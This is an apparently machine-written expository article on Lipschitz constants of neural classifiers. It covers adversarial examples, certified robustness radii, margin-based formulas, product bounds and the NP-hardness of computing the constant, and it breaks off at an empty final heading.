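# Lipschitz constants as a measure of neural classifier robustness, and the Lipschitz bounds of smoothed and averaged models

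## Classifiers, perturbations and the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch a change in its input. If the constant is 5, moving any input by 0.1 in any direction moves the output by at most 0.5. The German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz first wrote down the underlying inequality in 1864, in a study of Fourier series. Machine-learning researchers use the constant as a measure of a neural network's robustness because it limits how far a small disturbance of the input can move the output. For a classifier, a proven limit and the winning class's lead over the runner-up together give a distance within which no disturbance can change the result. A useful limit is hard to get for an ordinary trained network. Averaging a network's outputs over random noise is one way to get a limit that holds for any network.

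### From an image to a class

A classifier takes an input, usually an image in this literature, and returns one class from a fixed list. A neural classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The raw scores from the network's last layer are called logits. The softmax function turns logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, so people can read them as probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not change the prediction.

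The network is a chain of simple steps called layers. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector. A convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, is a linear layer that applies the same small filter at every position. Training sets the weights. The linear layers are separated by activations, which are fixed nonlinear functions that usually act on each number separately. The most common activation is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the network computes a single linear map inside each one.

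Two image datasets recur in the experiments. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and each photograph is a list of 3 × 32² = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that deep image classifiers fail on images altered too slightly for a person to notice. Given a correctly classified image and a wrong class, they looked for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network return that class. The exact search is intractable in general, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the wrong class, adjusting the weight between the two. For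 every network and image they tried, this produced a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original. They called such images adversarial examples. Biggio and colleagues had independently found the same weakness in support vector machines and neural networks.

Adversarial changes can cause far more errors than random changes of similar size. The 2013 experiments included a small network for MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random Gaussian noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. Testing a network on noisy images therefore gives little idea of its worst case.

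To speak of a "small" change one needs a measure of size, a norm. Three are in common use for a perturbation, the list of numbers δ that someone adds to the input:

- the ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries;
- the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values;
- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value.

Changing 100 pixel values by 0.1 each is a perturbation of size 1 in ℓ2, 10 in ℓ1 and 0.1 in ℓ∞. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 perturbation of size 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

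A robustness guarantee in one norm implies a guarantee in another, usually a weaker one. If an input has d numbers and none of them changes by more than r/√d, the ℓ2 size of the change is at most r. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses this on CIFAR-10, where √d is about 55. Robustness to ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.435 therefore implies robustness to any change of up to 2/255 in every pixel value at once.

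### Surviving attacks and being proven robust

One way to test a classifier is to search as hard as possible for adversarial examples, but a failed search is weak evidence of robustness because a better search might have found one. Robustness to the attacks that someone has tried is called empirical robustness. The best-known way to improve it is adversarial training, which means searching for adversarial examples during training and training the network on them. The aim is to lower the worst loss within some distance of each training input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the search finds this worst loss only approximately, so the training lowers an underestimate of it.

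*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) sums up the poor record of empirical defences. Seven of nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, had spoiled the gradients that attacks follow without making the network robust. Later evaluators broke all thirteen of the 2018–2020 defences they examined. Adversarial training has held up better, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) still singles it out among the empirical methods. However, it scales poorly with model size, does not carry over to other kinds of perturbation, and lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

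Certified robustness means there is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size, in a stated norm, changes the prediction at a given input. No attack invented later can overturn the proof, but the proven distance tends to be smaller than the true one. A method may prove robustness up to a distance of 0.2 at an input where the nearest adversarial example is 1.0 away. For noise averaging, the leading certified method on large networks, the proven distances are typically smaller than changes that people cannot see, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. A certified classifier is therefore not necessarily more robust than an uncertified one.

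Brau and colleagues also distinguish between how robust a classifier is and how easily its robustness can be certified. A network may be hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but its certificates are tiny if its inputs lie close to the boundary between classes. Brau and colleagues also caution that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, so if the network is wrong at an input, the certificate proves that it gives the same wrong answer nearby.

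### The Lipschitz constant

Take a function f, choose a norm for its inputs and a norm for its outputs, and look for a number L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which the inequality holds for all inputs x and y. Any proven upper limit on this constant is called a Lipschitz bound. The inequality also holds for any larger L, so a loose bound still gives a valid guarantee, though a weaker one. If x and y are restricted to a region around one input, the smallest L is the local Lipschitz constant there, which is never larger than the global constant and may be far smaller.

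A linear function shows how much the choice of norm matters. Let f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Changing the input by (a, b) changes the output by 3a + 4b, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest value of 3a + 4b when (a, b) has norm 1.

| Norm on the input | Worst change of size 1 | Lipschitz constant | Same number as a norm of the weights (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | ℓ2: √(9 + 16) |
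| ℓ∞ | (1, 1) | 7 | ℓ1: 3 + 4 |
| ℓ1 | (0, 1) | 4 | ℓ∞: the larger of 3 and 4 |

The last column shows a general rule that the Lipschitz constant of a linear function with a single output is the dual norm of its weights. For any norm, the dual norm of a vector w is the largest value of the inner product w · t over all t of size at most 1. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals.

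With the ℓ2 norm on inputs and outputs, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest singular value and the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. ReLU has constant 1 because it never increases the distance between two numbers. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that softmax has constant ½, where earlier papers had given 1. A bound on the change in the logits therefore gives a bound half as large on the change in the probabilities.

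The rule for linear functions extends to differentiable ones, with the gradient in place of the weights. If f has a single output and is differentiable on a convex region, its Lipschitz constant there is the largest dual norm of its gradient; *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022) gives a version for arbitrary norms. To see why, consider the straight line from x to y, which stays inside the region because the region is convex. Per unit of distance along this line, the output changes at a rate equal to the inner product of the gradient and the unit direction of travel, which is at most the dual norm of the gradient. Integrating along the line gives the Lipschitz inequality. No smaller constant works, because a short step in the worst direction, from a point where the gradient's dual norm is near its largest, comes arbitrarily close to equality.

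ReLU networks have kinks, where the gradient does not exist. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, extend the rule to these networks and to functions with several outputs. For several outputs, the matrix of all partial derivatives (the Jacobian) replaces the gradient. At a kink, they use every weighted average of the Jacobians from the adjoining regions. The norm of an average never exceeds the largest norm among the Jacobians averaged, so, as *LipBaB* (2021) points out, the kinks can be ignored when computing the constant. For a network with one output, the constant is the largest gradient norm in any of its linear regions.

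Software can compute the wrong slope at a point where the input to a ReLU is zero. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is 1. But the machine-learning library PyTorch takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, so it returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such cases arise only for a set of weights of measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost surely avoid them.

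### Margins, certified radii and certified accuracy

A "Lipschitz classifier" is a classifier whose scores are Lipschitz. The scores change gradually with the input, and the prediction flips when one score overtakes another. The predicted class itself cannot be Lipschitz unless it is the same for every input, because two inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close and still get different classes, so no finite L could bound the change.

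Robustness therefore depends on the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the first class's score exceeds the second's by 3x₁ + 4x₂. At the input (2, 1), the margin is 10. This difference in scores has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 5. The decision boundary is the line where the difference is zero, and its ℓ2 distance from (2, 1) is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, 10/5 = 2. No perturbation shorter than 2 can change the prediction, but one slightly longer than 2 does if it points straight toward the boundary.

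This distance is exact for a linear classifier. For a neural network, the same kind of division gives a certified radius within which the prediction provably stays the same, though the actual decision boundary may be much farther away.

A certified radius applies to a single input, so researchers describe a classifier's performance on a test set by its certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. If a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 test images right, and 500 of those have a certified radius of at least 0.5, its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 50%. Certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at radius zero and never increases as r grows.

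Salman and colleagues report empirical accuracy alongside certified accuracy. Empirical accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after an attack of size r. The true share of inputs that are both correct and robust lies between the two figures, because a proof can miss robust inputs and an attack can miss vulnerable ones. If certified accuracy is 50% and empirical accuracy is 65%, the proof is loose, the attack is weak, or both, but we can't tell which from these two numbers alone.

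### The layer constants of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues linked adversarial examples to Lipschitz constants in the same paper that introduced the term "adversarial example". They treated the network as a chain of layers and bounded the Lipschitz constant of each one. ReLU and max-pooling (a step that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values) have constants of at most 1, so they only had to compute bounds for the linear layers. They used the spectral norm of the matrix for a fully connected layer, which links every input to every output. For a convolutional layer, they computed the spectral norm from the Fourier transform of its filters.

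They did this for AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier. Its five convolutional layers had bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and its three fully connected layers had bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4. The product of all the layers' bounds is a bound for the whole network, and these eight alone multiply to about 790,000.

Brau and colleagues describe the large bounds as a preliminary explanation of adversarial examples, which slightly overstates what the bounds show. An upper limit of 790,000 allows the scores to change enormously under a tiny perturbation, but it does not establish that they do. The 2013 paper states that large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist, although small enough bounds rule them out. It suggests penalising each layer's bound during training.

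## How a Lipschitz constant gives a robustness radius

The margin determines how small a Lipschitz bound must be to rule out adversarial examples. Dividing the margin by the fastest rate at which it can shrink gives a certified radius. Published versions of this formula bound that rate differently, and their radii for the same classifier can differ by a factor of ten or more.

### The basic argument

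Let f_i(x) be a classifier's score for class i at an input x, and let A be the class it predicts there. The lead of A over another class i is f_A(x) − f_i(x). The prediction stays A as long as every lead stays positive.

Suppose the lead over class i, as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant L_(A,i). Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, derive the radius as follows:

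1. A perturbation δ changes the lead by at most L_(A,i) · ‖δ‖, by the definition of the constant.
2. In the worst case the whole change is a loss, so the lead at x + δ is at least f_A(x) − f_i(x) − L_(A,i) · ‖δ‖.
3. That quantity stays positive while ‖δ‖ is less than (f_A(x) − f_i(x)) / L_(A,i), so class i cannot overtake A within that distance.

The argument has to work for every other class, so the certified radius is the smallest of these ratios:

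r(x) = min over i ≠ A of (f_A(x) − f_i(x)) / L_(A,i).

The true distance to the decision boundary is at least r(x). Every perturbation strictly shorter than r(x) therefore leaves the prediction unchanged. The guarantee excludes perturbations of length exactly r(x) because two scores might tie there.

A class other than the runner-up can set the certified radius. Suppose A's score leads B's by 1 and C's by 1.5, and the Lipschitz constants of these two differences are 2 and 10. B needs a perturbation of at least 0.5 to catch up with A, but C might need only 0.15. The certified radius is therefore 0.15, even though C scores lower than B.

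### Getting the rate from the constants of the scores

People often have constants for the scores themselves and none for the differences, so they put an upper limit on L_(A,i) in its place.

If each class score has its own constant, A's score falls at a rate of at most L_A and the score of another class i rises at a rate of at most L_i, so A's lead over i shrinks at a rate of at most L_A + L_i. Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying Ensembles*, give the radius as the smallest value of (f_A(x) − f_i(x)) / (L_A + L_i) over all other classes i. If all classes share one constant L, this simplifies to margin/(2L). They note that most earlier work used the shared constant, which is the crudest of these options.

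Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, start instead from a single constant for the whole list of scores. If the score vector is L-Lipschitz with the ℓ2 norm on both inputs and outputs, they prove that no perturbation smaller than

margin / (√2 · L)

can change the prediction. The √2 appears because the two scores share one budget. Let a be the amount by which A's score falls and b the amount by which the other score rises. Both are entries of the same change vector, whose length is at most L‖δ‖, so a² + b² is at most (L‖δ‖)². The lead shrinks by a + b, and this sum is largest when the two changes are equal, at L‖δ‖/√2 each. Together they take √2 · L‖δ‖ off the lead. A factor of 2 would require both scores to use up the whole budget at once.

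Brau and colleagues give the general form. With the ℓp norm on inputs and outputs, the radius is margin/(2^(1/q) · L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The two norms do not have to match, and Luo and colleagues define constants for any pair of them. The input norm determines which perturbations the radius covers. The factor in front of L depends only on the norm for the scores:

| Norm on the scores | Worst change of size 1 | Radius |
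|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | A falls by 0.5, the other class rises by 0.5 | margin/L |
| ℓ2 | A falls by 0.71, the other class rises by 0.71 | margin/(√2 · L) |
| ℓ∞ | A falls by 1, the other class rises by 1 | margin/(2L) |

L differs from row to row because the same scores have different Lipschitz constants in different norms. When the scores are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, L is the largest of the class constants, so the last row is the same as the shared-constant formula.

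Whether the √2 formula or the one with separate class constants gives the better bound depends on the classifier. If the two scores are x₁ and x₂, the ℓ2 vector constant is 1, so the √2 formula bounds the rate at which the lead shrinks by √2, or about 1.41, while the class constants give a bound of 2. If the scores are 3x₁ and 0, the vector constant is 3, so the √2 formula gives 4.24, while the class constants give 3. The Lipschitz constant of the score difference is never larger than either bound, and is 1.41 in the first case and 3 in the second.

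For a network that ends in a linear layer, Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a way to bound the score differences for all pairs of classes using a single bound on the earlier layers. With 1,000 classes, this avoids a separate analysis of the network for each of 499,500 pairs. Let w_A and w_i be the rows of last-layer weights that produce the two scores, and let L_sub be a Lipschitz bound for everything before that layer. The lead is the dot product of w_A − w_i with the output of the earlier layers, plus a constant, so L_(A,i) is at most L_sub · ‖w_A − w_i‖.

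### An example in one dimension

An example from Petrov and colleagues shows how far apart the versions can be. The input is a single number x, and there are two classes:

- f₁(x) = 0.1x + 0.7 up to x = 3, and 1.1x − 2.3 beyond it;
- f₂(x) = 0.3x + 0.1 up to x = 3, and 1.3x − 2.9 beyond it.

At x = 2 the scores are 0.9 and 0.7, so the classifier predicts class 1 with a margin of 0.2. The steepest slopes, 1.1 for f₁ and 1.3 for f₂, both occur beyond x = 3.

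| Constant | Fastest rate at which the lead can shrink | Certified radius at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One constant for both classes | 2 × 1.3 = 2.6 | 0.077 |
| ℓ2 constant of the score vector | √2 × √(1.1² + 1.3²) = 2.41 | 0.083 |
| Separate class constants | 1.1 + 1.3 = 2.4 | 0.083 |
| Constant of the difference | 0.2 | 1 |

The difference f₁(x) − f₂(x) is 0.6 − 0.2x on both sides of x = 3. It reaches zero at x = 3, so the true distance to the boundary is 1, and only the last row gives this value. Both scores rise together, and the extra steepness beyond x = 3 cancels out in the difference, but the other three rows allow for one score falling at its steepest slope while the other rises at its steepest.

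Petrov and colleagues also use the slopes themselves, rather than a single number for their size, so the radius can differ by direction. Suppose we know the possible slopes of each score (0.1 or 1.1 for class 1, and 0.3 or 1.3 for class 2) but not which of them occur together. To the right, class 2's score can gain on class 1's at a rate of at most 1.3 − 0.1 = 1.2, which certifies a distance of 0.167. To the left, it can gain at most 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8, which certifies 0.25. Both are larger than the 0.083 in the table. If we use the slope of the difference between the scores, the certificate reaches 1 to the right and has no limit to the left, which is exactly the region where class 1 has the higher score. Certificates of this kind are never smaller than the ordinary Lipschitz ones, and Petrov and colleagues use them to study averages of several classifiers.

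The cancellation also matters for trained networks. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that adding the same function to every score leaves cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, unchanged. Training on that loss therefore puts no direct limit on how steep the shared part of the scores becomes. Adding 100x to both scores in the example raises the class constants to 101.1 and 101.3 and lowers the radius certified from them to about 0.001. The predictions do not change, and the radius certified from the difference between the scores is still 1.

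### Using a local constant

The formula so far uses Lipschitz constants that hold everywhere, but certifying perturbations of size up to 0.1 requires a bound only within 0.1 of x. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a certificate that uses only the gradients near the input. They argue that a global constant is poorly suited to a good classifier, because an ideal robust classifier has nearly flat scores over large regions with sharp transitions between them, and the global constant depends only on the transitions.

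Their certificate starts from a ball of radius R around x. Inside the ball, the lead over class i shrinks at a rate of at most L_(A,i)(x, R), the largest dual norm of the gradient of f_A − f_i anywhere in the ball. The straight path from x to any perturbed input in the ball stays inside it, so the earlier argument carries over, but only up to distance R. The certified radius is

the smaller of R and min over i ≠ A of (f_A(x) − f_i(x)) / L_(A,i)(x, R).

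Leaving out the cap at R can produce a false certificate. Suppose A leads by 1, and along the worst direction the lead shrinks at a rate of 0.1 up to distance 2 and at a rate of 8 beyond it. The local constant in the ball of radius 2 is 0.1, which gives a ratio of 1/0.1 = 10. But the lead is 0.8 at distance 2 and reaches zero after another 0.1, so the boundary is only 2.1 away. With the cap, the certificate is 2, which is correct and close to the true distance. The global constant of 8 would have given 0.125.

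The certificate holds for every R, so we can choose the one that gives the largest certified radius. A larger ball raises the cap, but it may also include steeper parts of the function, which lowers the ratio. Hein and Andriushchenko use binary search to find a good R. They add that for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the search for the steepest gradient can ignore the part of the ball outside that range, since it contains no valid images.

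In the one-dimensional example, local constants also recover part of the radius lost by using separate class constants. Within a distance of 1 from x = 2, the slopes are 0.1 and 0.3, so separate class constants certify a radius of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, six times the global figure. This is still only half the true distance, because adding the two slopes ignores that both scores rise together.

Hein and Andriushchenko compared local and global certificates for networks with a single hidden layer of 1,024 units. With no extra regularisation, the global radius averaged 69% of the local one on MNIST and 22% on CIFAR-10. The gap was largest on CIFAR-10 with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The global radius there averaged 13% of the local one. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. But their comparison does not isolate the benefit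 of using local certificates, because both radii rest on upper bounds and the global bound may simply have been looser.

### How much of the distance the certificate misses

Tsuzuku and colleagues tried to measure the separate losses between the certified radius and the nearest adversarial example. They estimated the actual global and local constants of a small convolutional network by searching for the largest gradients. They also ran an attack called DeepFool to find small adversarial perturbations. For an ordinarily trained network they estimated that

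- the exact global constant would give a radius 39.9 times as large as their proven bound did;
- exact local constants would enlarge the radius by another factor of 1.13;
- the perturbations that DeepFool found were 1.82 times as large again.

Most of the loss in certified radius on this network therefore came from the looseness of the bound, and very little from using a global constant. The estimates are rough, because a search for steep gradients can miss the steepest one, which makes the true constant look smaller and the bound look looser than it is. DeepFool can also miss the nearest adversarial example. Still, the factors multiply to about 82, close to the ratio between the median attack perturbation of 0.97 and the median certified radius of 0.012. A radius of 0.012 guarantees that changing about nine pixels by one brightness step each will not change the predicted class.

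When Tsuzuku and colleagues trained the same network for large certified radii, the three factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02. That is slightly more than the size of the perturbations that had fooled the ordinary network. Global constants can therefore be useful for a network with several layers, contrary to what Hein and Andriushchenko expected, provided that training keeps the bound small.

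### When the radius equals the true distance

Even with an exact Lipschitz constant, the certified radius is smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary unless the lead shrinks at the full rate the constant allows along the entire shortest path to the boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko show that linear classifiers meet this condition for any ℓp norm when the formula uses the Lipschitz constants of the differences between class scores.

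Nonlinear classifiers can meet it too. For a two-class classifier, define the signed distance function as the distance from an input to the nearest input of the other class, taken as positive if the prediction is class 1 and negative if it is class 2. Its sign gives the prediction, so the function can serve as the lead of class 1 over class 2.

This function is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) includes a direct proof, which considers two cases:

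- If x and y get the same class, one can travel from x to the other class by way of y. The distance from x is therefore at most ‖x − y‖ plus the distance from y, and the same holds with x and y swapped.
- If x and y get different classes, the straight line between them crosses the boundary. The distances of x and y from the boundary add up to at most the length of that line.

In both cases the signed distance function changes by at most ‖x − y‖, so it has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The certified radius is its absolute value divided by 1, which is by definition the distance to the boundary. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) adds that the function's gradient gives the direction of the boundary, so the function also gives the smallest adversarial perturbation. In the one-dimensional example, the signed distance function is 3 − x, which is the lead 0.6 − 0.2x divided by its constant 0.2.

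A classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can therefore draw any decision boundary between two classes, however complicated, and have a certified radius at every point equal to that point's distance from the boundary. The hard part is finding a network that computes the signed distance.

Brau and colleagues describe the shortfall of other 1-Lipschitz scores in terms of the gradient. The signed distance function has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. Where another score has a shorter gradient, it grows more slowly than the distance, so its certificate underestimates the distance. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) proposes a training loss whose best 1-Lipschitz solution approximates the signed distance function. A trained network will not fully reach that solution, so its certificates will be smaller than they could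 be. They remain valid for the network's own decision boundary because they depend only on the constant being at most 1.

### Why the scale of the scores does not matter

Multiplying every score by 10 leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so the predictions and the decision boundary stay the same. In the one-dimensional example, the margin at x = 2 rises from 0.2 to 2 and the shared constant from 1.3 to 13. The radius is 2/26 = 0.077, as before. The factor of 10 cancels in all the other versions of the formula too, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

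The rescaling does change the classifier's apparent confidence. If the scores are logits, softmax gives class 1 a probability of 0.55 before the rescaling and 0.88 after it, although the classifier is exactly as robust as it was. As Brau and colleagues stress, a large margin therefore doesn't indicate robustness unless the constant is known. A small constant doesn't indicate it either unless the margin is known. For example, a classifier with a shared constant of 1 and a margin of 0.1 has a certified radius of 0.05, while one with a constant of 1,000 and a margin of 500 has a certified radius of 0.25.

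Fazlyab and colleagues point out that common training losses increase the logit margin, but this does not necessarily move the decision boundary away from the training inputs, for example when the scores change rapidly near the boundary. They therefore add a term to the loss that favors a larger ratio of logit margin to Lipschitz constant.

Certificates should also use the logits where possible, and Tsuzuku and colleagues leave out a final softmax when they compute the radius. Softmax halves the bound on the Lipschitz constant, but it also at least halves the margin, so the probabilities never give a larger radius than the logits. If the logits have an ℓ2 Lipschitz bound of L, the probabilities have a bound of L/2 and a margin of at most 1, so their radius is at most √2/L, or about 1.4/L. A logit margin of 10 gives a radius of about 7.1/L.

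## Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Overestimating a network's Lipschitz constant by a factor of ten shrinks the certified radius by the same factor. The easiest bound to compute for a deep network is the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants, which can be more than a thousand times too large. Computing the exact constant would avoid this error, but it is NP-hard even for very simple ReLU networks. For slightly deeper ones, approximating the constant with any guarantee of accuracy is also NP-hard.

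### The product bound

Suppose a network has two layers, f₁ and then f₂, with Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂. Applying the definition to each layer in turn gives

‖f₂(f₁(x)) − f₂(f₁(y))‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖f₁(x) − f₁(y)‖ ≤ L₂ · L₁ · ‖x − y‖.

Repeating the step for further layers shows that the product of the layer constants is a Lipschitz bound for the whole network. ReLU has constant 1, so in the ℓ2 norm the product bound of a ReLU network is the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, computed this bound for a trained copy of AlexNet and got about 36 million. The layer bounds from 2013 multiply to 790,000, but they were for different trained weights.

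The product bound is exact only if some perturbation gets the maximum stretch from every layer. One obstacle is that the layers may stretch different directions. Suppose the first layer triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, while the next layer triples the second and leaves the first unchanged. Each has spectral norm 3, so the product bound is 9. Together they triple both coordinates, so the true constant is 3.

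The other obstacle is that ReLUs switch off. Consider the block

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals x for every x and therefore has constant 1. Its first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), and its second layer subtracts the second number from the first. Both have spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2. Here the directions line up perfectly, and without the ReLUs the block really would compute 2x. But one of the two ReLUs is always off, which removes half of the output.

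A chain of ten such blocks still computes x, but its product bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If x is one class's score minus another's, the decision boundary is at x = 0. An input at x = 1 is a distance of 1 from the boundary, but the product bound certifies a radius of only about 0.001. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) also uses this pair of ReLUs to carry a number unchanged through a layer.

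Scaman and Virmaux estimated the factor by which the product bound overestimates the Lipschitz constant at each ReLU layer of an idealised network. They assumed that each weight matrix stretches one direction far more than all the others, and that these directions are random and independent from layer to layer. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so with every ReLU on, almost none of one layer's largest stretch would carry over to the next. Switching off the best set of ReLUs raises the overlap, but only to 1/π, or about 0.32. For a network with five linear layers and four ReLU layers between them, the product bound is therefore about π⁴, or 97, times too large. In trained networks, the largest stretch is less dominant and the directions are not independent, so the overestimate per layer is usually smaller.

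They also trained networks with two inputs and 20 ReLUs in each hidden layer. With only two inputs, a search over a fine grid of points comes very close to the true constant:

| Layers | Product bound | Steepest slope on the grid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The product bound grows enormously with depth, even though the functions these networks compute do not get much steeper. A grid search is impossible for image inputs, and Scaman and Virmaux left open whether their estimate for AlexNet was close to the true constant.

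### Why the exact value is NP-hard

The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with one output is the largest gradient norm in any of its linear regions, so one way to compute it is to check every region. A hidden layer of 100 ReLUs divides a two-dimensional input space into at most 5,051 regions, which a computer can check in moments. With 100 inputs, all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off can occur, giving about 10³⁰ regions, too many to check. Searching for the steepest region by gradient ascent does not work either, because the network's gradient is constant within each region and so does not show which neighbouring region is steeper.

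Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no efficient algorithm computes the exact constant for every network. An algorithm is considered efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the length of its input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution to a "yes" case in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

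Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the ℓ2 constant is NP-hard for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. They started from a problem already known to be NP-hard, the minimisation of a concave quadratic function on a hypercube. With the sign flipped, the task is to choose numbers σ₁, …, σₙ between 0 and 1 that maximise

‖σ₁a₁ + … + σₙaₙ‖²

for given vectors a₁, …, aₙ. This function is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the hypercube, where every σ is 0 or 1. The problem is therefore to pick the subset of vectors with the longest sum, and there are 2ⁿ subsets.

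The network that encodes this problem is

f(x) = ReLU(a₁ · x) + … + ReLU(aₙ · x).

Wherever a ReLU is active, it adds its vector to the gradient, so the gradient in each region is the sum of a subset of the vectors. Because the matrix in the original problem has full rank, every subset of the ReLUs is the exact set of active ones for some input. The Lipschitz constant of f is therefore the length of the longest of these sums, and an algorithm that could compute it for every such network would solve the hypercube problem.

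For example, take the three vectors (4, 0), (−3, 3) and (0, 2). Their lengths are 4, 4.24 and 2, and the sum of all three has length 5.10. The longest subset sum leaves out the first vector and has length 5.83, which is the network's constant. The product bound is 9.46. Three vectors have only eight subsets, but each additional vector doubles that number.

Froese and colleagues extended the theorem from ℓ2 to every ℓp norm, still with one hidden layer.

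### Why approximation is hard too

Certification does not need the exact constant, since a bound guaranteed to be within a factor of 2 would lose at most half of the radius that the exact constant gives. But Jordan and Dimakis proved that, for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ constants, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a factor of N^(1−c), for any constant c > 0, where N is the length of the network's description. The worst-case error therefore grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Their proof relates the problem to finding the largest set of nodes in a graph with no edge between any two of them, which is one of the hardest problems to approximate. It also assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables. This is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

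A later result rules out efficiently approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor, for every ℓp norm, assuming only P ≠ NP. It follows from the difficulty of deciding whether a ReLU network g with one hidden layer and one output is positive for some input. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that this problem is NP-hard. It remains NP-hard when inputs are restricted to a region that contains some open set, so the difficulty comes from the ReLU layer, not the size of the search area.

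Now put one more ReLU after the output of g. The new network, ReLU(g), has two hidden layers:

- If g is never positive, ReLU(g) is 0 everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0.
- If g is positive somewhere, ReLU(g) is not constant and its Lipschitz constant is above 0. (The hard cases can have no biases, so g is 0 at the origin and cannot be the same positive number everywhere.)

An algorithm that approximates the Lipschitz constant within any fixed factor, even a million, has to return exactly 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would also decide whether g is ever positive.

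The argument also works in reverse. If we had a fast test for whether a network is constant, we could return 0 for constant networks and the product bound for all others. The Lipschitz constant of a non-constant network with rational weights can't fall below a positive number that depends on the length of the network's description. The product bound would therefore overestimate it by at most a finite, though possibly astronomical, factor. So ruling out every approximation factor amounts to showing that it is hard to tell constant networks from non-constant ones.

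The result requires two hidden layers because we can check in polynomial time whether a network with one hidden layer is constant. Each ReLU in such a network bends the function along a flat boundary that crosses the entire input space, and only ReLUs with the same boundary can cancel each other's bends, so it is enough to check the boundaries one at a time. A second hidden layer can make bends that stop or turn, so this check no longer works.

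### Networks with few inputs

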